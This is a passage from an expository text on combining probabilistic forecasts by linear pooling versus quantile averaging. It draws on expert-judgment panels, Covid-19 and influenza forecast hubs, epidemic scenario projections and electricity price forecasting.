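Cooke also reports how close the combined medians came to the true values. Cooke and colleagues calculated the relative error for the 569 questions whose answers were not zero. This is the distance between the median and the true value, divided by the true value, so a forecast of 300 when the answer is 200 has a relative error of 0.5.

| | Mean relative error | Geometric mean |
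|---|---|---|
| Average of the experts' medians | 1,472 | 0.63 |
| Average of the medians, performance weights | 279 | 0.42 |
| Median of the linear pool | 3.8 | 0.43 |
| Median of the linear pool, performance weights by question | 2.2 | 0.38 |

The mean error of 1,472 mostly reflects a single question. The 569 errors have a standard deviation of about 33,300, which is possible only if the largest accounts for at least nine-tenths of their sum. The geometric mean is much less sensitive to extremes and gives a fairer comparison. Cooke and colleagues also compared the errors question by question and found that the averaged medians' errors were typically 1.46 times those of the linear pool's median.

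On the salmonella question, the average of the 48 medians was 533, while the linear pool's median was close to the true value of 200. Experts' answers to many calibration questions differ by orders of magnitude, and one huge answer can dominate an ordinary average but barely move the linear pool's median.

Scale is part of this problem. The linear pool gives the same forecast on a linear or a logarithmic scale, but the quantile average does not. If two experts' medians are 10 and 10,000, their average is 5,005, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 316. Cooke's panels averaged the answers themselves. Averaging logarithms would reduce the damage from extreme answers, but it would not correct the experts' overconfidence.

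### Does performance weighting hold up?

Performance weighting had the best combined score in 40 of the 49 panels, but the scores and the weights came from the same questions. Optimising the cut-off typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight, so a lucky expert can appear skilled.

To check this, Cooke and colleagues set the weights using 80 per cent of each panel's calibration questions, scored the result on the rest, and averaged over all such splits. Performance weighting beat the equally weighted linear pool on the combined score in 42 of 49 panels. Its mean statistical accuracy was lower, at 0.43 against 0.54, but its greater informativeness outweighed this. Colson and Cooke (2017) had earlier run the same test on 33 panels, in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, and found an advantage in 26.

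Other researchers had found weaker evidence for performance weighting. Colson and Cooke report that Clemen, who removed one question at a time, found an advantage in 9 of 14 older panels, which was not statistically significant. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage on 28 panels but none on 40. Cooke argues that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weighting, because it gives more weight to the experts who did badly on the removed question and then tests the combined forecast on that question.

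Performance weights help only if some experts are consistently better than others. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times. The real panel's average accuracy exceeded that of 95 per cent of its shuffled versions in 20 of the 49 panels, compared with the two or three expected if differences between experts were only noise.

Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*, repeated the comparison with five measures of accuracy. Performance weighting scored better than equal weights on all but one, a measure based on the CRPS that does not detect some important biases. An analyst with good calibration questions can therefore use performance weighting instead of either equal-weight average. It is about as sharp as the quantile average and much better calibrated.

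### The dispute over sea-level rise

In 2013, Bamber and Aspinall published a forecast of how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea. They invited 26 experts, 13 of whom replied, and asked each for the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the rate of rise in 2100 from Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica. They combined the answers using performance weights, fitted distributions to the results and added up the rise over the century. Their 95th percentile for the rise over 2010–2100 was 84 centimetres.

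De Vries and van de Wal (2015), in *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise*, used the same answers and got a 95th percentile of 53 centimetres. They objected that weighting the experts hid strong disagreement among them, especially about the worst case. They treated all the experts as equal, fitted a curve at each percentile to the spread of the experts' answers, and called the result a "consensus distribution". Its median was 35 centimetres, against 29 in the original study, and the distance from the median to the 95th percentile was 18 centimetres instead of 55.

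Bamber and colleagues replied that the consensus distribution was an unorthodox way of averaging quantiles, and pointed to that method's record on the 33 panels. They wrote that students who meant to average distributions often averaged quantiles by mistake. Bamber and colleagues' mathematical argument is incomplete. Fitting a constant to the answers by least squares does give the average answer, but de Vries and van de Wal fitted a cubic curve to the ranked answers. They took their figure of 53 centimetres from the middle of the resulting spread, which is closer to a median of the experts' quantiles than to an average.

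In *Response to commentary* (2016), de Vries and van de Wal accepted that "consensus" was perhaps the wrong word. They maintained their main objections, that only 5 of the 13 experts had received more than a negligible weight and that the total rise depended on assumptions the experts had never seen. They also reported that they couldn't reproduce the original study's equal-weight results, which they took to be simple averages of the experts' answers. Those results came from a linear pool, and Bamber and colleagues had already described this confusion.

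Much of the gap between 84 and 53 centimetres may not come from the choice of average. When de Vries and van de Wal kept the performance-weighted answers and changed only an assumption about the lowest possible rise, the 95th percentile went from 84 to 117 centimetres. Results from the other panels don't prove the 53-centimetre figure wrong. On the 2012 ice-sheet panel in Cooke's table, the quantile average passed at the 5 per cent level with a statistical accuracy of 0.08, though the linear pool scored 0.49. The ice sheets' actual contribution by 2100 will be a single outcome, so it can't show which distribution was calibrated.

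### Interpolating instead of combining

Cooke accepts quantile averaging for a different task, estimating a distribution that lies between two known ones. Suppose experts have given distributions for the width of a pollution plume 10 and 20 kilometres downwind, and an analyst needs the distribution at 15 kilometres. The plume widens with distance, and the uncertainty about its width normally grows too.

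Suppose the forecasts of the width are normal distributions, with a mean of 500 metres and a standard deviation of 100 at 10 kilometres, and a mean of 900 and a standard deviation of 180 at 20 kilometres. The linear pool of the two has a standard deviation of 247 metres, so the forecast for 15 kilometres would be less certain than the forecast for 20. Its density would also have a trough near 700 metres, where one would expect a peak. The quantile average is a normal distribution with a mean of 700 and a standard deviation of 140.

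The linear pool's variance exceeds the variance at the farther point whenever the squared difference between the means is more than twice the difference between the variances. Here the means differ because the plume gets wider, which is no reason to be less certain at 15 kilometres. But when two experts give different means for the same quantity, at least one of them is off, and the linear pool's extra variance allows for that.

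## Forecasts of Covid-19 deaths in the United States

The expert panels had about ten test questions each, whereas during the pandemic dozens of teams forecast Covid-19 deaths every week for the whole United States and for each state, and the outcomes were known within a month. The teams submitted their forecasts to the Covid-19 Forecast Hub, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched in April 2020. By May 2022 the Hub held more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. Each week the Hub combined the latest forecasts into one, which the CDC used in its official communications.

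About half of the teams forecasting deaths used compartmental models, which track how people move between groups such as the susceptible, the infected and the recovered. The others used statistical methods, machine learning or simulations of individual people.

### Twenty-three numbers instead of a curve

For each place and each of the next four weeks, each team sent the Hub its quantiles of weekly deaths at 23 levels: 0.01, 0.025, every multiple of 0.05 from 0.05 to 0.95, 0.975 and 0.99. The CDC's earlier influenza competition had collected probabilities for bins instead, as *Mixture distributions for probabilistic forecasts of disease outbreaks* (2023) explains. The Hub's format makes it easy to average quantiles, whereas bins make it easy to compute the linear pool, as in the economic surveys.

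Computing a linear pool from the Hub's forecasts requires filling in each team's cumulative distribution between the reported quantiles. Taylor and Meng did this with straight lines. For example, if a team's 0.5 quantile is 200 deaths and its 0.55 quantile is 210, its probability of at most 204 deaths is 0.52. Taylor and Meng extended the curve beyond the last quantile by the distance between the last two quantiles. If the 0.975 quantile is 300 and the 0.99 quantile is 320, the distribution ends at 340.

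These assumptions matter little. Taylor and Meng got very similar results when they cut every distribution off at its 0.01 and 0.99 quantiles. Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026), in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, fitted smooth curves to influenza forecasts and tried both normal and lognormal tails. The two linear pools had average scores of 34.393 and 34.394.

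The Hub scored forecasts by the average quantile score, doubled to approximate the CRPS. Epidemiologists call this the weighted interval score, and it is the same as the mean quantile score that Taylor and Meng used. Here it is measured in deaths.

### From the mean to the median

The Hub first averaged the teams' quantiles, then in July 2020 switched to taking their median at each level. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, explain that teams occasionally submitted wild forecasts because of software errors, wrong assumptions or faulty data. In February 2021, for example, Ohio's figures contained a large spike in deaths. A few days later the data provider spread those deaths over earlier weeks. The teams' forecasts from the uncorrected figures differed by orders of magnitude. In most weeks the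 mean and the median scored about the same, but the mean sometimes failed badly.

Extreme forecasts have little effect on the median, even when they are right. When an epidemic is growing exponentially, for example, only one or two models may capture the growth. The Hub's median forecasts were generally lower than its mean forecasts, which worsened calibration for cases, where the combined forecasts already tended to be too low.

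In November 2021 the Hub switched its forecasts of deaths to a weighted median of the ten models with the best scores over the previous 12 weeks. The weight on model m depended on its relative score rₘ, which compares its recent accuracy with that of a baseline that carries the latest weekly count forward:

$$w_m=\frac{e^{-\theta r_m}}{\sum_{k}e^{-\theta r_k}}$$

Each week the Hub chose the value of θ that would have worked best over those 12 weeks. When θ is 0, all models get the same weight. When θ is 3, a model with a relative score of 0.7 gets about two and a half times the weight of a model with a relative score of 1. The weighted median at each level is the smallest value for which the models with forecasts at or below it hold at least half of the total weight.

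Weighting models by past performance worked for deaths because some models were consistently good. Reported cases give early warning of deaths, and the better models used them. Cases had no comparable early indicator, and the best case models kept changing. In July 2021 a single model predicted the rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave. The weighted combination gave that model more influence just as it began to overshoot, and a few weeks later it was the worst model. The Hub kept equal weights for cases, and from January 2022 it capped any model's weight at 0.3 in its weighted combinations.

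Ray and colleagues also considered a linear pool. The Hub's intervals were usually about midway in width among the teams' intervals, and for deaths they tended to be too narrow. A linear pool would have given wider intervals when the teams disagreed, but it would have needed a way to screen out wild forecasts without also removing the few that had correctly predicted a surge.

### The linear pool against the quantile average

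Taylor and Meng compared the two averages on 52 series of weekly deaths: the national total, the 50 states and the District of Columbia. The forecasts came from 84 consecutive weeks, from June 2020 to January 2022. They set aside the first ten weeks to estimate the parameters of other methods, scored the forecasts from the remaining 74, and averaged the scores over the four horizons. They also left out any forecast that the Hub had excluded as clearly unrealistic.

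| Series | Mean quantile score, linear pool | Mean quantile score, quantile average |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 949.1 | 897.3 |
| 17 states with the most deaths | 69.2 | 80.1 |
| 17 states in the middle | 27.7 | 28.5 |
| 17 states with the fewest deaths | 8.2 | 8.5 |
| All 52 series | 52.6 | 55.5 |

The linear pool was better in all three groups of states, and the quantile average was better for the national series. The last row understates the linear pool's lead in the states, because the national series makes up about a third of the linear pool's total score. Without that series, the average scores are about 35 for the linear pool and 39 for the quantile average.

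The 17 states with the most deaths produce nine-tenths of the state-level gap in score between the quantile average and the linear pool. In those states, the quantile average's mean score is 16 per cent worse than the linear pool's, but the average of the percentage gaps in each state is only 8.6 per cent. A few states with large scores must therefore account for much of the difference.

Outliers could have this effect. An outlier like the inflation panelist who expected 5 per cent moves every quantile of the quantile average but mainly the upper tail of the linear pool. Suppose 20 teams forecast a state's deaths with normal distributions, each with a standard deviation of 30. Nineteen have a mean of 200, and the other, misled by a spike in the data, has a mean of 1,000. Both combined forecasts then have a mean of 240, but the quantile average's central 50 per cent interval, from 220 to 260,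 excludes the 200 that nearly every team expected.

| Level | Linear pool's quantile | Quantile average's quantile | Linear pool's penalty if 200 die | Quantile average's penalty if 200 die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 202 | 240 | 1.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.99 | 1,025 | 310 | 8.3 | 1.1 |

The real forecasts show a similar pattern. Over all 52 series, the quantile average did worse than the linear pool at most quantile levels but better at the extreme upper ones. A hospital planner would have done better to use the linear pool to estimate the most likely range and the quantile average to prepare for a 1-in-100 week.

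### Why the national series might be different

Taylor and Meng do not explain the reversal, but errors in the data are one possible reason. If a state releases a backlog of death certificates all at once, its weekly count can multiply while the national total hardly changes. Extreme forecasts should therefore be rarer at the national level, so the linear pool's resistance to them should matter less there.

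The national linear pool also seems to have been badly calibrated in a way that past data could correct. Taylor and Meng lowered its score to 884.5 by weighting the teams by past accuracy. They then passed the weighted pool through a beta distribution, as Gneiting and Ranjan proposed, which lowered the score to 810.3, the best national score of any method they tried. The same correction made the scores worse in all three groups of states. The national improvement is consistent with a pool that was too wide, but a beta transformation can also shift a forecast up or down.

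Taylor and Meng's switching rule, which they also tried on the economic surveys, chose the quantile average for the national series on all 74 dates, so the reversal did not come from one late, unusual week. But this is a single series covering a year and a half, and its forecasts overlap from week to week. The states also differed from one another. The blend of the two averages that best fitted past data stayed close to the quantile average for Florida and close to the linear pool for Texas.

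### The median is the same in both directions

The Hub's median combination avoids the choice between the two averages. Hora and colleagues showed in 2013 that taking the median of the teams' probabilities at each number of deaths gives the same distribution as taking the median of their quantiles at each level.

With five teams, the median of their probabilities and the median of their quantiles give the same curve. The median probability of at most x deaths is at least u exactly when three or more teams put that probability at u or higher. A team does so exactly when its quantile at level u is at most x. Three or more of the five quantiles are then at most x, and so is their median.

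Taylor and Meng prove this for any odd number of teams. With an even number, the usual median is the average of the middle two values, so the result again depends on whether one takes the median of the probabilities or of the quantiles. With two teams, the median of the probabilities is the linear pool and the median of the quantiles is the quantile average.

Over all 52 series the median combination scored 51.5, better than either average, and it has no parameters to estimate. Averaging at an angle between the vertical and the horizontal, with the angle fitted to past data, scored the same. On the national series the median combination scored 914.1, between the two averages. Its largest gain over the quantile average was in the 17 states with the most deaths, where it scored 68.1 and the quantile average scored 80.1. If the teams are calibrated, the median combination is too wide, as Hora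 and colleagues also found, but less so than the linear pool.

### Trimming

Jose, Grushka-Cockayne and Lichtendahl proposed in 2014 leaving some forecasts out before averaging, to control the width of the linear pool. Exterior trimming removes the forecasts with the lowest and highest means, which usually makes the pool narrower. Interior trimming removes forecasts from the middle, which makes the pool wider and so suits overconfident forecasters.

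Suppose five teams issue normal forecasts with a standard deviation of 10 and means of 80, 95, 100, 105 and 150 deaths.

| Forecasts included | Mean of both averages | Standard deviation, linear pool | Standard deviation, quantile average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 106 | 25.6 | 10 |
| Exterior trimming: without 80 and 150 | 100 | 10.8 | 10 |
| Interior trimming: without 100 | 107.5 | 28.0 | 10 |

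Trimming changes the width of the linear pool by changing how much the remaining teams disagree. The quantile average of these forecasts has the same width whichever teams remain, so trimming can only move its centre. The median combination here is the middle team's forecast, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10.

The combiner can also trim the probabilities separately at each number of deaths, dropping the highest and lowest and averaging the rest. Dropping all but the middle probability gives the median combination.

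Taylor and Meng trimmed whole forecasts by their means and chose the percentage to remove from past data.

| Mean quantile score | All 52 series | United States | 17 states with the most deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 52.6 | 949.1 | 69.2 |
| Linear pool, exterior trimming | 50.7 | 896.4 | 67.0 |
| Linear pool, interior trimming | 53.7 | 951.0 | 72.3 |
| Quantile average | 55.5 | 897.3 | 80.1 |
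| Quantile average, exterior trimming | 55.0 | 897.0 | 79.3 |
| Quantile average, interior trimming | 61.5 | 897.4 | 98.0 |

Exterior trimming made the linear pool score as well as the quantile average on the national series and improved its scores in the states. Much of the national pool's excess width therefore probably came from a few teams with extreme forecasts. When Taylor and Meng averaged the percentage improvements over the 52 series, the exterior-trimmed linear pool did better than every other method they tested, including those that weighted the teams by past accuracy.

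Exterior trimming helped the quantile average much less, even in the states where the median did well. One possible reason is that the percentage to trim, a setting the median doesn't need, was based on earlier weeks and was too small when there was an extreme forecast.

### Influenza forecasts since the pandemic

FluSight, the CDC's influenza forecasting challenge, has also collected 23 quantiles since it resumed in 2022, now for weekly hospital admissions. Shandross and colleagues combined its forecasts from 42 models over the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons and scored the combined forecasts for the states and territories.

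| | Linear pool | Median combination | Quantile average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score relative to the baseline (lower is better) | 0.730 | 0.800 | 0.838 |
| Mean absolute error of the median (admissions) | 52.4 | 52.1 | 54.6 |
| Coverage of the 50 per cent interval | 57% | 48% | 46% |
| Coverage of the 95 per cent interval | 96% | 81% | 78% |

The linear pool had by far the best 95 per cent intervals, although its 50 per cent intervals were too wide. Its advantage came largely from 2022–23, when influenza arrived unusually early and had a large peak that many models underestimated. In the calmer season before that, the two quantile methods were more reliable.

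The CDC still uses the unweighted median for its official influenza forecast. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (*Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, 2026) compared it with six combinations that weighted the models by their recent scores. At least one of the six beat the median in each of three seasons, but not the same one each time. The weighted quantile averages had scores 2.3 to 3.6 times as bad as the median's for the national forecasts of 2022–23. Two seasons later, one of them scored 20 per cent better than the median.

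The linear pool is still used for longer-range projections. Shandross and colleagues report that a trimmed linear pool performed best for Covid-19 projections made months ahead, where models tend to be more overconfident.

*Flusion*, the most accurate entry in the 2023–24 FluSight season, averaged the quantiles of three models (Ray, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Two used gradient boosting, a machine-learning method that adds up many small decision trees, and the third was a time-series model. Flusion's score relative to the baseline was 0.61, against 0.73 for the official combination of all the teams. FluSight's linear pool of all the teams' forecasts that season scored about the same as the official combination and was slightly better calibrated.

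Averaging contributed little to Flusion's success. In a later re-run, the better of its two gradient-boosting models scored 0.625 alone, and all three of its models together scored 0.622. The accuracy came mostly from training that gradient-boosting model on several sources of influenza data and on all locations at once.

Flusion's components were also much better calibrated than most of the Hub's models. In the re-run, the components' 95 per cent intervals contained 94.7, 94.4 and 91.7 per cent of outcomes, and the quantile average's intervals contained 96.3 per cent. Averaging the quantiles of these nearly calibrated forecasts already gave intervals that were slightly too wide, and a linear pool, which has a larger variance, would probably have given wider ones still.

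The team used a linear pool once, in the first week of the season, when the latest hospital figures were provisional. They made one set of forecasts with those figures and another without them, and pooled the two with equal weights. The spread between the two sets reflected doubt about whether to trust the figures, and a quantile average would have removed most of that spread.

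## A simulated epidemic: what disagreement between models means

In the comparisons of surveys, panels and epidemic forecasts, researchers could wait for the outcomes and score both averages. Howerton and colleagues ask how to choose between the averages when such scoring isn't possible. They distinguish forecasts, which predict what will happen, from scenario projections, which predict what would happen if, say, half of all adults had a booster by October. Events rarely match a scenario exactly, so a gap between a projection and the later figures may come from the model or from the scenario's assumptions. Officials sometimes also have to act before any outcomes are known.

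Their answer depends on why the models disagree. If each model represents a future that could happen, the combined forecast should keep the differences, as the linear pool does. If the models are noisy estimates of one true distribution, their differences are like sampling error, and the quantile average removes them.

Shandross and colleagues state the case for the linear pool more exactly. If each model's distribution has a probability, equal to its weight, of being the true one, then the linear pool is the correct forecast, because a draw from it comes from each distribution with that probability.

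### Two futures or one

Suppose two models project a town's total cases of a new disease over a year. One assumes that infection gives lasting immunity, and its forecast is normal with a mean of 800 and a standard deviation of 100. The other assumes that immunity wears off and people can be reinfected, and its forecast is normal with a mean of 1,600 and the same standard deviation. The linear pool of the two forecasts has peaks at 800 and 1,600, while the quantile average has a single peak at 1,200.

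If biologists think the two assumptions are equally likely, the total is about as likely to be near 800 as near 1,600, and very unlikely to be near 1,200. But the models might instead treat immunity in the same way and differ only because each team estimated the transmission rate from patchy early data, one too low and the other too high. If those errors cancel, the total will be near 1,200.

| Where the outcome really falls | Expected CRPS, linear pool | Expected CRPS, quantile average |
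|---|---|---|
| Around 800 or around 1,600, equally likely | 228 | 344 |
| Around 1,200 | 172 | 56 |

Choosing the wrong average worsens the expected CRPS by 116 cases in either row. The two losses are always equal, because issuing one forecast when another is true worsens the expected CRPS by the distance between their CDFs, which is the same in both directions. Someone who must pick one of the two averages and cares only about the CRPS should therefore pick the one that matches whichever reading of the disagreement seems more likely.

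### Four models and ten possible truths

Howerton and colleagues built a simulation in which they controlled why the models disagreed. Each of four models simulates an outbreak over 52 weeks among 1,000 people, none of them immune at the start. The transmission rate is roughly the number of people an infected person infects per week early in the outbreak. It is centred on 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8 in the four models, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each. Infection lasts about a week. In a model with waning immunity, recovered people become susceptible again after 26 weeks on average.

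The researchers tried three arrangements. In the first, all four models assumed lasting immunity. In the second, two models assumed lasting immunity and two assumed waning immunity. In the third, every model gave lasting and waning immunity equal probability. They ran each model 100,000 times, summarised its runs as 999 quantiles, and combined the four models with equal weights, once by averaging distributions and once by averaging quantiles.

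They set the true transmission rate to each of the four models' central rates in turn, and then to the average of those rates, 1.5. Combining these five rates with lasting or waning immunity gave ten possible truths. They generated 1,000 synthetic outcomes from each and scored both averaged forecasts by the CRPS.

### Total cases

If immunity lasts, nobody is infected twice and the total can't exceed 1,000. If it wanes, the disease either dies out after the first wave, with 500 to 1,000 cases, or stays in the population and causes 1,500 to 2,000.

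The two averages were similar when all four models treated immunity in the same way. When the models were split between lasting and waning immunity, both averages had a peak between 500 and 1,000 cases, but the upper peak was between 1,500 and 2,000 for the linear pool and between 1,000 and 1,500 for the quantile average. For example, at a high quantile level, the models with lasting immunity might have a quantile of 900 and those with waning immunity 1,700. The average of these quantiles is 1,300, which falls between the two real possibilities.

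The linear pool had the better CRPS on 84 per cent of the synthetic outcomes. The design favoured it, because half of the simulated true epidemics had waning immunity, as did half of the models. The result therefore shows how the pool performs when its premise is true, but gives no evidence about how often that is the case.

### Peak cases

The same models also predicted the peak, the largest number of new cases in any one week. Waning immunity hardly affects the peak, because it comes in the first wave, before immunity has worn off. The models' predictions differed mainly because their transmission rates differed.

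Here the quantile average scored better on 54 per cent of the outcomes, and on 71 per cent when the true rate was the models' average. Two of the ten simulated truths used that average rate, so the quantile average must have scored better on only about half of the outcomes in the other eight.

A 71 per cent share of wins is close to the most one could expect. If outcomes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, the correct forecast beats one with the same mean and a standard deviation of 3 only about 70 per cent of the time, because the wider forecast wins whenever the outcome is far from the centre. The simulation has about the same ratio of standard deviations, since that of the transmission rate is 0.2 within each model and 0.3 across the pool.

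Adding a fifth model with a much higher transmission rate, 2.4, did not change the pattern. Howerton and colleagues compared trimmed and untrimmed versions of both averages. One of the quantile averages scored best on 59 per cent of outcomes for peak cases, and one of the linear pools scored best on 70 per cent for total cases. The best method for combining the same models depended on the quantity being predicted.

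### When errors do not cancel

In the simulated truths that most favoured the quantile average, the average of the models' transmission rates was exactly right. Real modelling teams' errors rarely cancel out so exactly, especially when there are few teams.

Suppose outcomes have variance σ², and every model has the right variance but a mean that is off by an independent random error with variance τ². The models then disagree only because of noise. The average of n models' means has an error with variance τ²/n, so the combined forecast should have variance σ² + τ²/n. The quantile average has variance σ², which is too small. The linear pool's variance is, on average, σ² + τ²(n − 1)/n. The table uses σ² = τ² = 1.

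| Number of models | Right variance | Quantile average | Linear pool, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.50 | 1 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 1 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 1 | 1.90 |

With two models, the linear pool has the right variance on average even though the models disagree only because of noise. With three, the variances of the linear pool and the quantile average are off by the same amount, and with more than three the quantile average is closer. So the advice to average the noise away suits a hub with forty teams better than one with three.

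The calculation also assumes that each model has the right variance. If the models are overconfident, the linear pool may be better even when their disagreement is noise. Besides noise and different possible futures, disagreement can come from different information, as with Fay and Gus, the two sales forecasters who each see a different part of the orders.

### Mixed differences and shared mistakes

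In practice, models in a group usually differ for several reasons at once. Howerton and colleagues suggest that models may fall into subsets with similar assumptions, which would call for one method within each subset and another across them. Suppose two models that assume lasting immunity project 700 and 900 cases, and two that assume waning immunity project 1,500 and 1,700, all with a standard deviation of 100. Averaging the quantiles within each pair and then pooling the two results would give peaks at 800 and 1,600, each with a standard deviation of 100. Pooling all four models directly would give peaks at the same two values, but each would have a standard deviation of 141.

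To do this, someone has to know why the models differ, and modelling teams don't always publish enough detail. Even knowing why may not settle the matter. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which collected projections several months to a year ahead, once gave its teams common assumptions about the average duration of immunity and its minimum level. The projections still disagreed substantially, because some models were very sensitive to the exact path by which immunity declined. That disagreement could be seen as real scientific uncertainty or as an accident of how the teams wrote their models.

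A mistake that all the models share is worse, because it causes no disagreement. If all four simulated models assume lasting immunity but immunity wanes, the total may reach 1,700, while both averages assign zero probability to any total above 1,000. Howerton and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic truths always lay within the range the models covered, which is unlikely in reality.

The US hub had this problem repeatedly. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, found that changes in the dominant variant led to major departures from the scenarios in 7 of 14 published rounds. Unanticipated variants emerged an average of 22 weeks into the projections.

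The hub chose a linear pool because its organisers judged that the models represented different hypotheses about the world. From the fourth round, they trimmed it. They evaluated the projections only for the scenarios closest to what had happened, and excluded the weeks after an unanticipated variant took over. This left 31 per cent of the combinations of scenario and week. On these, the trimmed pool scored better than the untrimmed pool and the median combination. Its 95 per cent intervals contained 79 per cent of weekly case counts, compared with 40 per cent for the typical single model.

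This success fits the principle but is weak evidence for it. The models' 95 per cent intervals contained only 40 per cent of outcomes, so a wider combination would have helped whatever the disagreement between models meant. The trimmed pool's intervals were still too narrow.

### A hospital with a threshold

For a hospital, the median forecast may matter less than the chance of running out of beds. *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty* gives the example of a county with 200 hospital beds. The combined projection's median peak was about the same under a policy of remaining closed as under a two-week intervention, but the chance of exceeding capacity was 11 per cent under the closure and 34 per cent under the two-week intervention. Single models tended to capture less than half of the combined projection's uncertainty.

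Howerton and colleagues warn that using the linear pool when it is inappropriate will exaggerate the chance of extreme events and may lead to needlessly drastic action, while using the quantile average when it is inappropriate may leave people unprepared. Suppose the hospital in the town with two futures needs extra staff if there are more than 1,400 cases in the year. The chance of this is 49 per cent under the linear pool and 2 per cent under the quantile average. But for a threshold of 1,100, the quantile average gives the higher chance, 84 per cent against 50, because 1,100 lies below its single peak and between the linear pool's two peaks.

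Suppose the extra staff cost 1 million euros and not having them when they are needed costs 10 million. Hiring is worthwhile if the chance of needing them is above 10 per cent. At the 1,400 threshold, the hospital should therefore hire if it trusts the linear pool, but not if it trusts the quantile average.

If both futures are equally likely, not hiring costs 4.9 million on average, which is 3.9 million more than hiring. If the total will really be near 1,200, hiring wastes about 0.8 million on average. The CRPS penalised the two mistakes equally, but here failing to hire is the more expensive one, so the hospital should hire unless it is more than 83 per cent sure that the disagreement is noise.

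Even a hospital that was sure of this would have reason to doubt the 2 per cent, because two noisy models that differ by 800 cases are a poor guide to the truth. If we increase the variance of a normal forecast centred on 1,200 to allow for the error left in the average, it has the same variance as the linear pool and gives a 31 per cent chance of more than 1,400 cases.

Timing adds another difficulty, because the quantiles that hubs collect describe each week separately. Suppose a hospital has 300 beds. One model forecasts 400 patients in November and 100 in January, and another forecasts the reverse. Averaging the quantiles month by month gives 250 in both months, so the hospital appears to have enough beds. The linear pool gives a 50 per cent chance of 400 patients in each month. Under both models a shortage is certain at some point, but neither combined forecast shows this, because it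 is visible only in each model's complete path through the winter.

Sherratt, Srivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Characterising information gains and losses when collecting multiple epidemic model outputs*, studied this loss in the European COVID-19 Scenario Hub. Five teams supplied 5,920 simulated paths of cases and deaths in Belgium, the Netherlands and Spain for up to a year from July 2022. Week by week, a linear pool of the teams' quantiles gave almost the same result as putting all the paths together. The median of the teams' quantiles was much narrower and lost both the high autumn and winter incidence projected for Spain and the repeated peaks projected for Belgium. In a tenth of the paths, the total exceeded that of the previous year. Weekly quantiles, however combined, could not have given a meaningful estimate of that share.

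A planner can also compute the decision under both averages before trying to work out what the disagreement means, as Howerton and colleagues recommend. For the hospital worried about 1,400 cases, hiring is worthwhile under both averages if the extra staff cost less than about 230,000 euros, and under neither if they cost more than 4.9 million.

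## Electricity prices and a method between the two averages

In Europe's day-ahead electricity markets, a daily auction sets a separate price for each hour of the next day. Each market therefore produces 24 outcomes a day, so a few years of data allow a much sharper comparison than the 22 annual outcomes behind the euro-area survey results. A modeller can also produce many forecasts to combine by running different models, or one model with different settings, on the same public data.

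Electricity prices are hard to forecast. Uniejewski (2023), in *Forecasting wholesale electricity prices to support decision-making in power companies*, explains that nobody can store large amounts of electricity efficiently, so production has to match consumption at every moment. If a power station fails or demand surges, expensive back-up plants have to start and the price spikes. If there is too much power on the grid, the price can fall below zero, and producers pay customers to take it. A combined forecast therefore needs an accurate centre for ordinary hours and tails that allow for extreme ones.

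### Studies that disagree

Uniejewski, Marcjasz and Weron (2019), in *On the importance of the long-term seasonal component*, were the first to apply both averages to electricity prices. They used one data set from a 2014 forecasting competition and another from Nord Pool, the Nordic exchange. Most of the models, which Weron (2018) described in a talk with the same title, shared one regression. It predicted an hour's price from the prices at that hour one, two and seven days earlier, the previous day's lowest price, expected demand and the day of the week. The models differed in how they smoothed out the slow movement of prices before fitting the regression. Both averages beat the individual models, and the linear pool was generally better.

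Marcjasz, Uniejewski and Weron (2020) confirmed this in *Probabilistic electricity price forecasting with NARX networks*, using small neural networks instead of the regression. But in 2021 Uniejewski and Weron got better results from the quantile average than from the linear pool. According to Taylor and Meng, the linear pool's distributions in that study were too wide.

In the 2021 study, Uniejewski and Weron fitted one model 25 times, to stretches of past data ranging from eight weeks to two years. A model fitted to only the last eight weeks reacts much faster to a change in the price level than one fitted to two years, so their forecasts can differ widely. The networks in the 2020 study differed mainly in their training runs, so their forecasts were probably closer together.

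As the example of Fay and Gus showed, the more the forecasts disagree, the more overconfident they must be for the linear pool to have the right width. Many electricity forecasts are overconfident. Quantile regression averaging, a popular way to make such forecasts, takes several single-number forecasts and finds, for each quantile level, the weighted sum of them that would have had the lowest quantile score on past data. The two best teams in the price track of the 2014 competition used it, but its distributions are often too narrow. Agrawal and O'Sullivan (2026), in *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts*, cite a test on Nord Pool in which its 90 per cent intervals contained only 80.9 per cent of prices. The 2021 study corrected this with a penalty that removes unhelpful forecasts from the sum, and improved the quantile score by 2 to 3 per cent. One conjecture is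 that the components in the earlier results were narrow and disagreed little, while those in the later one were better or disagreed more.

The question was still open in 2023, when two papers made opposite choices. *Smoothing Quantile Regression Averaging* (2023) built five predictive distributions from five transformations of the price data and, in one variant, combined them with a linear pool. Nitka and Weron used only quantile averages in *Combining predictive distributions of electricity prices* (2023), because they wanted a sharp forecast with a single peak and because their models supplied 99 quantiles each, so a linear pool would have required interpolation.

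### Spikes in the British market

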